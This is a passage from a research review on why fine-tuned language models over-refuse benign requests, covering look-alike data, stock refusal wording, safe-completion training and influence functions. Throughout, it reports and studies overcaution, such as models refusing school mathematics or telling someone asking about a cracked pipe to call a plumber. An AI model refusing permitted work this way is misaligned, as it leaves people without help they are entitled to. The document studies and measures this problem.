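The matched examples did far better than Alpaca on over-refusal, even though there were almost 90 Alpaca examples for each matched one. After supervised fine-tuning with matched data, over-refusal stayed above the untrained baseline on every test except one, where both were zero. This contradicts the paper's description of over-refusal as falling "below the baseline level", which happened only in a few results from the other training methods, such as Koala under reinforcement learning.

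Harmful compliance was also higher than in the Alpaca runs. The increase was modest after supervised fine-tuning, but the rate on SORRY-Bench tripled under reinforcement learning.

The Alpaca runs are also suspiciously bad. One model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, which have little in common with burglary or fraud. Lu and colleagues also mixed 20,000 Alpaca examples with 1,000 refusals, and their three models refused between 28% and 66% of the same OR-Bench prompts. Matched examples might therefore have a smaller advantage over a better-tuned general mix, although the models and training settings differed.

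A further test avoids this problem by comparing matched examples with looser versions of the same examples. Dropping up to one element raised refusals on Koala from 21.1% to 54.6%, and the loosest versions raised them to 60.3%. Compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. On these figures, helpful examples must stay very close to the refused prompts, because a small change removed almost all of the advantage over Alpaca. Repeating the runs with other random seeds would show whether the advantage consistently shrinks that abruptly.

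### What keyword scoring does to these figures

Xue and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a listed phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", and as compliance otherwise. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that phrase matching agreed with human judgement on 90.0% of XSTest responses, while the WildGuard classifier agreed on 96.3%. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) examined 200 responses from 32 models. Phrase matching was right about 93.0% of the responses it labelled as refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly those worded indirectly.

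If it missed as many here, the 59.2% on OR-Bench would imply a true refusal rate of about 98% (59.2 × 0.930 / 0.564), and the advantage of matched data on that test would almost disappear. This is unlikely, because models trained on stock refusals tend to repeat the wording of those refusals. Missed refusals can't explain the mathematics results, because the same correction would raise 1.0% to less than 2%.

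The scoring can overstate or understate harmful compliance. It counts an indirect refusal or a nonsensical reply as compliance, and a reply that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions as a refusal.

Another automatic judge may not be better. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people checked 500 responses that a language-model judge had labelled as refusals, and at least two of them found a substantive answer in 136 of the responses. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier for harmful content cannot measure over-refusal, because a needless refusal contains nothing harmful. Reading a sample of responses from each training run would show whether the scoring favours one run.

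### Words, topics and framings

López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse political manipulation and tried several kinds of harmless data. One set, FakeHarm, contains 11,955 prompts that use dangerous-sounding words innocently, such as morphine in an academic chemistry setting. On these prompts, they trained the model to keep the response probabilities it had before safety training.

Adding FakeHarm to the refusals sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. However, ten of FakeHarm's 18 types of prompt correspond to the ten types in XSTest, so the test mostly measured performance on kinds of prompt already covered in training. According to the paper's text, harmful compliance fell, but according to a figure caption, it rose from near zero. A rise is more plausible, because refusal-only training had left little room for a fall.

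The same team also built boundary pairs, in which a harmless and a harmful request share a political topic. One pair has a harmless question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy and a harmful request to argue that the agency's conduct was malicious. The table shows the results of adding about 5,000 of the harmless requests from these pairs to a mix of refusals and general helpful data. The held-out pairs came from an earlier version of the prompt generator.

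| Model | Boundary examples | Harmless halves: refused | Harmful halves: refused | XSTest safe: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 53.0% | 90.6% | 13.2% |
| | Yes | 4.6% | 87.8% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 82.0% | 85.3% | 18.0% |
| | Yes | 28.7% | 81.0% | 19.2% |

The boundary examples greatly reduced over-refusal on political topics but did not reduce it on prompts with alarming words. In the recipes the team repeated with a second random seed, over-refusal rates changed by at most 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain drops of about 50 points.

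The source of the helpful responses also matters. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced the responses to about 5,000 general prompts, which came from an outside dataset, with the model's own. In two versions of the training mix, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% and from 25.2% to 4.4%, while harmful compliance rose modestly. The first drop is only slightly larger than the differences between seeds. The team had also checked that the new responses were not refusals, so the new source, the check, or both could have reduced over-refusal.

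Gupta and colleagues tried to correct a shortcut based on framing. Their framed harmless requests cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's over-refusal from 83.8% to 49.0%, but also raised its compliance with framed harmful requests from 2.1% to 5.1%.

The benefit depended on which harmful prompts the team chose. Gupta and colleagues measured each candidate prompt's difficulty by sampling 64 responses from the model and calculating the share judged harmful. The figures above come from training on the hardest half of the usable prompts. When the team trained on a random half instead, the harmless examples cut over-refusal from 78.6% to 30.0%, and harmful compliance rose from 3.1% to 7.9%. The team suggests that training only on the hardest prompts makes a model refuse more aggressively, while a broader selection helps it make finer distinctions.

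Their method for collecting harmless examples may have limited the improvement. They sampled four responses to each prompt and discarded the prompt if all four were refusals, which removed about 9% of the prompts. Helpful examples were most needed for these prompts. A similar filter in FakeHarm removed only 63 prompts.

### Separating look-alikes before teaching refusal

Lu and colleagues' account suggests another remedy, reducing the similarity K before the model learns to refuse. In contrastive refinement, they first train a model to represent 250 safe XSTest prompts differently from 500 harmful prompts from the Helpful and Harmless data, then apply ordinary safety fine-tuning. In the first stage, the loss pushes the two groups apart at a middle layer of the network, most strongly for the pairs that are hardest to separate, while the later layers stay frozen.

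The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning alone and with simply adding the 250 safe prompts and helpful answers to the fine-tuning data. Each cell gives the percentage of OR-Bench prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts that received a safe response.

| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Look-alikes added | Contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 / 72 | 31 / 77 | 17 / 81 |
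| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 / 95 | 47 / 95 | 29 / 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41 / 93 | 41 / 91 | 15 / 91 |

Contrastive refinement reduced over-refusal in all three models with little or no loss of safety. It had other drawbacks, such as lowering Llama-3-8B's score on a test of difficult science questions from 56% to 51%.

Simply adding the look-alikes helped only one model on OR-Bench. The models also still refused 16% to 26% of XSTest's safe prompts, even though they had been trained on helpful answers to those same prompts. The 250 look-alikes were probably too few among more than 21,000 examples. The comparison shows that contrastive refinement makes better use of a small set, but a larger set might have worked without refinement.

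The theory behind the method is less conclusive than the results. Lu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size of K and prove that their loss lowers the bound's main term, but lowering an upper bound doesn't guarantee that K itself will fall. However, they estimated K between harmful prompts and look-alikes before and after the first stage, and found that it fell substantially.

### When look-alikes make a model less safe

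*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024), an earlier paper with the same first author, reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained models on 20,000 general examples and penalised them for harmful responses to 1,000 harmful prompts, with no refusals in the data. Over-refusal still increased as the models became safer, following roughly the same curve as in models trained on refusals. Over-refusal can therefore arise without examples that pair a cue with a refusal, although the idea of refusal triggers might suggest that such examples are necessary. The effect of discouraging one kind of answer can apparently spread to similar prompts too.

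The team then tried to reduce over-refusal by adding 3,335 look-alikes, five for each alarming word in the harmful prompts. Another language model, Mixtral, wrote the answers. Llama 7B ended up less safe with these examples than without them. When the team increased the penalty on harmful responses, the model began to give answers that weren't in English.

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham suspect that training on model-written text caused the damage. But the look-alikes also outnumbered the harmful prompts by more than three to one, and the learning-dynamics account predicts that each look-alike would make the model more likely to answer harmful prompts again. A run with 3,335 ordinary prompts, also answered by Mixtral, would help distinguish these explanations.

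More direct evidence comes from *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which found that training safety-tuned models to answer harmless look-alikes they had initially refused could make them comply with harmful requests too. Developers who add look-alikes should therefore keep refusals of similar harmful prompts in the data and measure both kinds of error again.

### Which shortcuts each kind rules out, and which it adds

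For each kind of helpful example, the table lists the main shortcut that those examples contradict and another that could still fit the data if developers used only that kind.

| Helpful examples | Shortcut they contradict | Shortcut that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Refuse everything | Refuse on any cue that ordinary requests lack |
| Alarming words in innocent uses | Refuse on an alarming word | Refuse on a jailbreak framing |
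| Harmless requests in jailbreak framings | Refuse on the framing | Refuse plain requests with an alarming word |
| Harmless halves of boundary pairs | Refuse the whole topic | Refuse on an alarming word |
| Harmful prompts with the harm removed | Refuse on the objects or activities in those prompts | Answer any request that claims to be legal |

The last shortcut comes from the look-alikes. If many rewrites add "legally", as the filing-cabinet example does, the word becomes a cue for answering, and a burglar could add it to get an answer. The review *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warned that edited counterparts could introduce new misleading correlations in this way.

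Boundary pairs may have a similar problem. In both pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless half is a question and the harmful half is a command. A model could tell them apart by format, and the held-out pairs would not reveal this if they follow the same pattern. Contrastive refinement took all its safe prompts from one collection and all its harmful prompts from another, so the model could partly separate them by style. The improvement on OR-Bench, which comes from a different source, suggests that the model learned more than style.

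A fixed template can also limit what a model learns from look-alikes. When Wang and colleagues put alarming words in the same position in every harmless prompt, the training had much less effect on other prompts than when the position varied. They infer that the models learned to discount words in that position. A model trained on such look-alikes could score well on held-out prompts from the same template and still over-refuse others.

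One solution is to apply each template to both harmful and harmless requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model, uses the same role-plays, claims of authority and other wrappers for harmful prompts and their harmless twins, so the wrapper alone doesn't predict the label. In the filing-cabinet example, this would mean also adding "legally and securely" to some of the burglary requests and still training the model to refuse them.

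## What does rewriting the responses show that deleting examples does not?

Adding or deleting examples changes which prompts a model trains on. Suppose an auditor deletes 100 refusals of burglary requests and over-refusal falls. The deletion removed a topic, the phrase "break into", 100 refusal labels and 100 copies of "I'm sorry, but I cannot", and any of these changes could have caused the fall. Replacing the deleted examples with neutral ones keeps the number of examples constant, which rules out quantity as the cause but none of the other changes.

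Response rewriting removes much of this ambiguity. In the loss for supervised fine-tuning, the prompt x stays the same and only the response y changes. If D_a and D_b are two versions of the data with the same prompts but different replies, the effect of the rewrite is

m(D_a) − m(D_b),

where m is again some measured behaviour, such as the over-refusal rate. The topics, the wording of the prompts and the number of examples are the same in both runs, so they can't explain the difference. An auditor can rewrite every refusal or only those that attribution methods pick out as influential.

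A rewrite can still change more than the auditor intends. Removing a sentence shortens the reply and changes its opening, and may turn a refusal into an answer.

### Splitting a refusal into a statement and a reason

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim split each refusal into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. They took 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, in which 1,922 of 2,163 replies give a stock statement and then a reason. They added 1,024 general examples from Alpaca, had a language model rewrite the refusals in several ways, and fine-tuned four base models on each version.

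One training prompt is a request for ways to make counterfeit money. The full reply is an apology followed by the reason for refusing. A generic version of the reason is only that "this kind of behavior" is illegal, while a request-specific version is that counterfeiting money is illegal.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered after each kind of training. OKTest, like XSTest, contains benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, while AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests.

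| Refusals in the training data | XSTest safe | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Reason, then statement | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reason only, generic | 66 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Reason only, naming the request | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Removing the statement raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 39% to 71%, and naming the request raised it to 80%. The other three models showed the same order. Mistral-7B went from 49% to 75% and 83%, Gemma-2-9B from 44% to 68% and 72%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 37% to 65% and 72%. Deleting examples could not have produced this result, because every version of the data declines the same 256 requests.

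The loss in safety was small. Without the statement, Llama's compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6%, but it rose only from 0% to 2% when GPT-5.1 replaced the usual judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On four further tests that included jailbreak prompts, average harmful compliance was 20% with the reason alone and 21% with both parts.

Moving the statement to the end raised compliance on XSTest by 21 points. This is the most controlled comparison in the table because the words barely change. A language model writes from left to right, so if its training refusals open with an apology, the first token determines whether it refuses or answers, before it has written anything about the request.

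Kim and Kim measured how sure the models were of that first token, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of each possible token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain. On harmful prompts, Llama's average was 0.04 after training with both parts and 1.11 after training with the reason alone. On XSTest's safe prompts it was 0.25 and 0.84.

A model trained on hundreds of refusals that open the same way will have low entropy on its first word whatever made it refuse, so low entropy doesn't prove that the model relies on alarming words. The researchers therefore blanked out one token of the prompt at a time and recorded which ones changed the entropy most. They classified these influential tokens by hand for 79 XSTest prompts. After training with both parts, the influential tokens were "risky" ones in 48 prompts and meaningless ones in 24. After training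 with the reason alone, they were meaningful parts of the request in 78.

A similar effect appeared without fine-tuning. When Kim and Kim put example conversations in the prompt of the Llama base model, it answered 52% of XSTest's safe prompts if the example refusals had both parts and 81% if they had only reasons. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model imitating a format rather than learning a new rule from the data.

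### What else did the rewrites change?

Length can't explain the results. The reasons averaged 361 characters and the statements 89, so Kim and Kim also trained models on only the first sentence of each reason, which averaged 98 characters. Llama trained this way answered 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, slightly more than when trained on the full reasons.

They also varied the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048. Over that range, Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 48% to 16% with statements alone, but only from 71% to 70% with reasons alone. Bianchi and colleagues had found that over-refusal grew as they added examples from the same dataset, and these runs suggest that the stock wording of the replies was part of the cause. Adding examples still increased over-refusal in some models. Qwen's compliance, for example, fell from 65% to 54% even with reasons alone.

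The scoring raises a more serious doubt. On harmless prompts, the judge counts a response as a refusal if it contains any refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it then gives the requested information. In one of the paper's examples, a response that apologises for having no physical abilities and then explains how to shoot a goal in football counts as a refusal. Training on the statement makes such apologies more likely, so some of the gap between 39% and 71% may come from responses that apologised and then helped.

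Kim and Kim compared the judge with human raters and found good agreement (kappa of 0.81), but only on responses from a model trained on reasons alone, whose training data contained no stock apology. Having people rate responses from both models would show how much of the gap is a difference in politeness.

Some rewrites also turned refusals into answers. One training prompt asks for the consequences of putting a fork in the microwave for five minutes. The original reply declines to give instructions, then explains that the metal can spark, damage the oven and start a fire. Removing the first sentence leaves a good answer to the question, so the rewrite corrected an example that was wrongly labelled as a refusal. If many of the 256 examples are like this, the models trained on reasons saw fewer refusals of harmless questions, which would reduce over-refusal for a different reason from the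 one the paper gives. An auditor could check this by reading the 256 prompts and repeating the runs without the harmless ones.

### Is the refusal to blame, or the repetition?

A stock statement expresses a refusal and is nearly the same every time, and either property could matter. Kim and Kim separated the two properties with two more rewrites. In the first, each reason follows the phrase "Thank you for asking!", which is repetitive but doesn't express a refusal. In the second, each reason follows one of 15 refusal statements, whose different styles make them less repetitive. The table gives the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered.

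| Model | Stock statement and reason | Thanks and reason | Varied statements and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 44 | 55 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 | 55 | 63 | 75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44 | 51 | 44 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 54 | 43 | 65 |

The polite phrase did almost as much damage as the refusal in Llama and Mistral, and less in Qwen. Qwen answered 73% of the OKTest prompts when trained with the phrase and 76% when trained without it. The judge's rule about disclaimers can't explain the drops, because thanking a user is not a disclaimer. They probably occurred because the phrase appeared only in the safety examples, so a model that had begun with "Thank you" tended to continue with a warning. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one such model thanked the user, called pipe work potentially dangerous and recommended a plumber.

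On this test, varying the statements improved Llama's and Mistral's results by 14 to 16 points and Qwen's by 6, but left Gemma's unchanged. It also raised Mistral's compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench from 1% to 10%. Repetition therefore accounts for some of the over-refusal in some models, but opening with a refusal seems to cause more.

Refusals in public safety data are repetitive. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared about 100,000 safety replies from each of three datasets with 100,000 general ones. The number of distinct two-word sequences, as a share of all two-word sequences, was 4.8% for WildJailbreak, 10.3% for the safety part of the Tulu 3 mixture and 15.2% for WildGuardMix, against 20.5% for the general replies. The safety replies were also easier for models to predict on average, which the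 team interprets as overconfidence in memorised refusal templates.

The same team then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures with different shares of safety data. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest was 63% with no safety data, 84% with 40% safety data, and 97% with only safety data. They attribute the rise to overfitting on repetitive refusals. But a larger share of safety data also puts more refusals in the training mixture, however varied their wording, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of repetition as the 15 statements do. The 63% rate with no safety data also suggests that something besides the refusal templates made this model refuse.

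As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose an extra loss that they describe as penalising the model's internal activations for varying mostly along a few directions. It raised the score on XSTest from 51% to 86%. However, minimising the formula they print would reward that concentration, not penalise it. The improvement may be real, but it is weak support for their account of how repetition causes over-refusal.

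Training a model on refusals it wrote itself doesn't solve the problem either. López-Ávila and colleagues used a model's own refusals instead of outside templates to train it to refuse political manipulation, and the resulting model was still over-cautious. However, those refusals may have been repetitive too.

### Attaching the refusal to one word

XSTest diagnosed "lexical overfitting" from the behaviour of finished models. Kim and Kim tested the idea by building a lexical shortcut into the data. They used 256 harmful prompts, each containing "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", with about 51 prompts per word. In each of five versions of the data, replies opened with a refusal statement only if the prompt contained one chosen word. The other replies gave only reasons. They then tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per word.

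The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered, with the chosen word's result in bold.

| Word that triggers the statement | "drug" | "kill" | "money" | "steal" | "shoot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 82 | 60 | 64 | 88 |
| "drug" | **70** | 86 | 42 | 70 | 88 |
| "kill" | 80 | **76** | 42 | 64 | 88 |
| "money" | 86 | 80 | **36** | 64 | 88 |
| "steal" | 86 | 84 | 42 | **52** | 90 |
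| "shoot" | 80 | 80 | 42 | 64 | **72** |

Compliance fell for the chosen word every time, by 6 to 24 points. Some of these drops are tiny on their own, since 6 points is only three prompts. But in all 20 combinations of the four models and five words, the version trained to refuse on that word had the lowest compliance for it of the model's five versions, or tied for the lowest. If the choice of word made no difference, this should happen in only about four or five of the 20.

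This is direct evidence that a model can learn a shortcut from a link between a word and a refusal in the data, because the prompts, the reasons and the decision to decline were the same in all five versions. The strict judge also matters less here, because even if a model apologised and then answered, the word must have prompted the apology.

The effect extended beyond the chosen word. Llama's compliance on "money" prompts fell from 60% to 42% in all four versions that attached the statement to another word. Attaching it to "money" lowered compliance by 24 points compared with the model trained with no statements, but by only 6 points compared with those four versions. The model with no statements might have scored unusually well on "money" by luck, which would make all the others look worse. But Gemma's compliance fell similarly, from 60% to between 32% and 40%, so chance is a less likely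 explanation. Many harmless questions about money may resemble fraud closely enough that any stock refusals in the data affect them.

The next table separates the two effects. It shows the drop in compliance relative to the model that saw no statements, averaged over the five words. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Model | Drop for the chosen word | Drop for the other words | Due to the choice of word |
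|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.6 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.2 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8 | 6.7 | 8.1 |

In Gemma and Qwen, nearly half of the drop also occurred for words that never appeared with a stock refusal in training. Stock refusals therefore seem to teach the model both to associate the words around them with refusing and to refuse more in general. An audit that tested only the chosen word would attribute both effects to the word association.

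### Rewarding safe answers instead of correct refusals

Kim and Kim changed how a model declines requests without changing which ones it should decline. OpenAI changed the intended distinction itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training OpenAI's model to give the most helpful answer that stays within a safety policy, rather than to decide whether to answer a prompt.

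They were mainly concerned with dual-use prompts, which ask for information that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose. In their example, two prompts ask for the same technical details of an electrical circuit for igniting fireworks, but one sounds like an engineering problem and the other slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned to refuse, answered the first in full and flatly refused the second.

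The new method begins with supervised examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s,

where s runs from 0 for a serious violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance with it, and h measures helpfulness on the same scale. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and well-explained refusals. The table applies the formula, with invented scores, to a question about how thieves steal cars. The policy allows only a broad overview of common methods in reply.

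| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overview of common methods | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Refusal training would give the bare refusal full marks on a prompt labeled "harmful" and none on a prompt labeled "harmless", while the new reward gives it a low score on both.

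To compare the two methods, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. Three to five people compared the models' responses to each of 2,000 real user prompts on illicit topics, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The table includes the same comparison for two released models.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model |
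|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is the better evidence, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in much more than their safety training. Raters judged the model a little safer and much more helpful with safe-completion training. The share of clearly unsafe responses fell by a third. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, automatic grading showed about the same safety and a half-point gain in helpfulness on a four-point scale.

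The largest gain in the automatic grading was more than a point of helpfulness on malicious prompts. This is less impressive than it looks, because the grading scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response with helpful alternatives 3, and the reward encourages offering such alternatives. The human raters were not given such a scale, so their preference is more convincing.

The supervised examples and the reward also changed together in this comparison, so it doesn't show which one helped. Kim and Kim's results suggest that adding reasons might be part of the explanation. Dropping the stock opening probably isn't part of it, because GPT-5's own reply to the fireworks question still begins with "Sorry".

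### The case for each target

The main argument for judging the answer instead of the prompt is that a prompt often doesn't show what the user intends. Someone asking about fireworks may be a licensed technician or a bomber, and no label for the prompt will be right for both. A limited answer does less damage when the model misclassifies the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues found that when their safe-completion models produced unsafe responses, those responses tended to be less harmful than the ones from refusal-trained models.

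There is still a case for refusing when the user's purpose is clearly harmful. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short companion to the paper, acknowledges that refusal training "can work quite well for obviously harmful prompts". In the matched comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained model on malicious prompts about illicit activity, although the extra failures were probably mild. OpenAI's policy still requires the model to refuse when a user states an intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

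A partial answer can also reveal too much. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on sets of dual-use prompts, warns that a high-level answer isn't necessarily safe just because it is abstract. A bare refusal avoids this risk and is much easier to check.

Outside testing has been less favourable to GPT-5, a family of models that OpenAI trained with safe completions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. Futurism reports that the group judged 63 of GPT-5's responses harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. According to DIGIT, GPT-5 also encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

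The difference of 11 responses could be chance, and the two models differ in many ways, so this isn't a test of the training method. It does reveal a gap in OpenAI's evidence, because the prompts in the matched comparison covered illicit activity, sexual content, hate and sensitive information, but not self-harm. A general answer that is safe for a curious student may be dangerous for someone in crisis, and offering to continue may be the wrong way to help that person.

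*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the boundary between refusing and answering but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals. This suits a developer who is satisfied with that boundary and wants refusals to be more useful. It doesn't help with a prompt like the fireworks question, where the boundary itself is the problem.

### Auditing a target that isn't a yes-or-no label

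Whether a behaviour counts as a shortcut depends on which distinction the designers intended to teach. o3 was right to treat the two fireworks prompts differently if the intended distinction is the user's apparent purpose, but the suspicious wording was a misleading cue if the distinction is how dangerous the supplied information is. The auditor therefore needs to know which distinction the designers intended before running any of the usual tests.

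The written rule has to describe responses instead of prompts. For each topic, it should state which details a response may contain, which it must leave out, and which circumstances are exceptions, such as a stated intent to harm. Readers then label each training response by what it supplies. The four kinds of response in *OpenSafeIntent* are a starting point for these labels: a refusal, a high-level answer, a concrete answer to a safer version of the task, and a direct answer to the original request.

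Two labels are not enough even for experienced judges. In *BanglaShield* (2026), which tests models on prompts in Bangla, two automatic judges assessed 24,267 responses. They agreed 81.9% of the time on whether the model had behaved correctly, but only 48.2% of the time on whether it had complied. Most of the disagreement came from partial answers and redirections, which one judge might label as compliance while also rating the amount of help as zero.

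Refusal rates also become much less informative, because they don't distinguish between kinds of partial help. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts and found nine that refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help with at least 10% of them. This help ranged from a full laboratory protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection towards harmless information.

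Besides contrast pairs of prompts, the data needs pairs of responses to the same prompt that match in tone and length, with only one including the forbidden detail. Without such pairs, a model might learn that a safe answer is one with no numbers, or one that ends by recommending a professional. The auditor can still look for these cues by counting, but must now compare acceptable and unacceptable responses rather than refused and answered prompts. For the cue-flip test, the auditor now rewords a dual-use prompt without changing what it asks for, then checks whether the model supplies the same details.

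Severity matters as well as frequency, but measuring it only as a share of unsafe responses can mislead. Suppose one model gives 10 unsafe responses to 100 prompts, 4 of them severe, and another gives 20, 5 of them severe. The severe share of unsafe responses falls from 40% to 25%, even though the number of severe responses rises. Yuan and colleagues guard against this by also reporting severity over all responses. By that measure, the safe-completion models again produced fewer of the more severe failures.

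## Can a refusal be traced to particular training examples?

In the ablation and rewriting experiments, the researchers decided in advance which examples to change. Training data attribution starts from a behaviour, such as refusing to explain how to kill weeds, and ranks the training examples by how much each one contributed to it. Leave-one-out retraining could measure each contribution directly, but covering just the safety examples in Olmo 3 Think's supervised data would take about 90,000 training runs. Attribution methods estimate the results of this retraining from the one model that developers have already trained.

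### The influence function

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which comes from statistics. Let θ be the parameters of the trained model, N the number of training examples, and ℓ(z_i, θ) the loss on example z_i. Let f(θ) measure the behaviour, for instance the average log-probability that the model gives to refusals of some chosen prompts. Removing z_i and retraining changes f by approximately

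(1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_i, θ).

Here ∇ is the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter, and ᵀ turns the first list from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

At the end of training, the loss gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing one example shifts the parameters by H⁻¹∇ℓ, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat. Taking the dot product of this shift with ∇f gives the change in behaviour. Researchers usually report an influence score, −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ, which is positive if giving the example more weight would raise f.

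Suppose a model has one parameter, w, which is its refusal score for any prompt containing "kill". Every other prompt gets a score of 0. The label is 1 for refuse and 0 for answer, and the loss is half the squared difference between score and label. Four of the ten training prompts contain "kill". The designers want three of these refused, and the fourth is a benign look-alike labeled 0, as are the other six prompts. The best fit is w = 0.75, and H is 0.4 because only four of the ten losses depend on w. Let f be w, the refusal score for a new prompt containing "kill".

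| Removed from the data | Gradient of the loss | Estimated change in w | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answered look-alike | 0.75 | +0.19 | +0.25 |
| One refused "kill" prompt | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| One prompt without "kill" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three refused "kill" prompts | −0.75 in total | −0.19 | −0.75 |

The estimates rank the single examples correctly but are somewhat too small. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, the estimate for one example would be within 0.3% of the true value. The estimate for removing all the refusals would still be only a quarter of the true change, because adding up individual effects ignores that when one example is removed, the others partly make up for it.

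### Assumptions that fail in large networks

The formula requires that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually don't meet this requirement, because their loss has flat and downward-curving directions and developers rarely train until it stops falling. If the loss is flat in some direction, H has no inverse, so researchers alter H slightly to give it one, which also changes what the formula estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result for a neural network is better read as how the trained model responds to extra weight on an example than as a prediction of what retraining without that example would produce.

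The Hessian is also far too big to compute, with about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and estimates its curvature from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. The crudest option ignores curvature and compares the two gradients directly, much as Lu and colleagues did to explain how refusal spreads between prompts.

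Even a perfect estimate of a single example's effect might not be much use, because retraining with a different random seed can change a model's behaviour more than removing that example does.

### Checking the estimates against real retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find examples known to matter. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the other model got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. They then looked at the ten sentences ranked most influential for each item. The share containing the construction reached 86% for one kind of grammar but only 30% for another. For facts, the share was at most 35%. Many of the remaining sentences were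 related to the item. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But simple word matching scored 100% on the construction for which influence functions scored 30%.

Dai and colleagues tested groups of examples instead. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that directly contained the phenomenon and deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. After retraining, accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than it did after deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The drop was larger than with random deletion for every phenomenon in all five models. A ranking by influence can therefore identify a group of examples that matters even if the individual estimates are poor.

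Results from chat fine-tuning are less encouraging. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples and tried to find the examples that caused seven behaviours, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They deleted the 10% or 25% of examples that each attribution method ranked highest, then retrained. For most behaviours, this did no better than deleting examples at random. Refusal of potentially harmful requests was the main exception. A model trained only on coding problems didn't learn to refuse, but adding the examples ranked highest for refusal taught it to.

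The difference probably comes from what the model could do before fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the other behaviours were already present and that almost any chat data would bring them out, whereas fine-tuning taught refusal. This is encouraging for tracing refusals, but their test covered refusals that the designers wanted. Over-refusal may be harder to trace because it can arise from a pattern across many examples.

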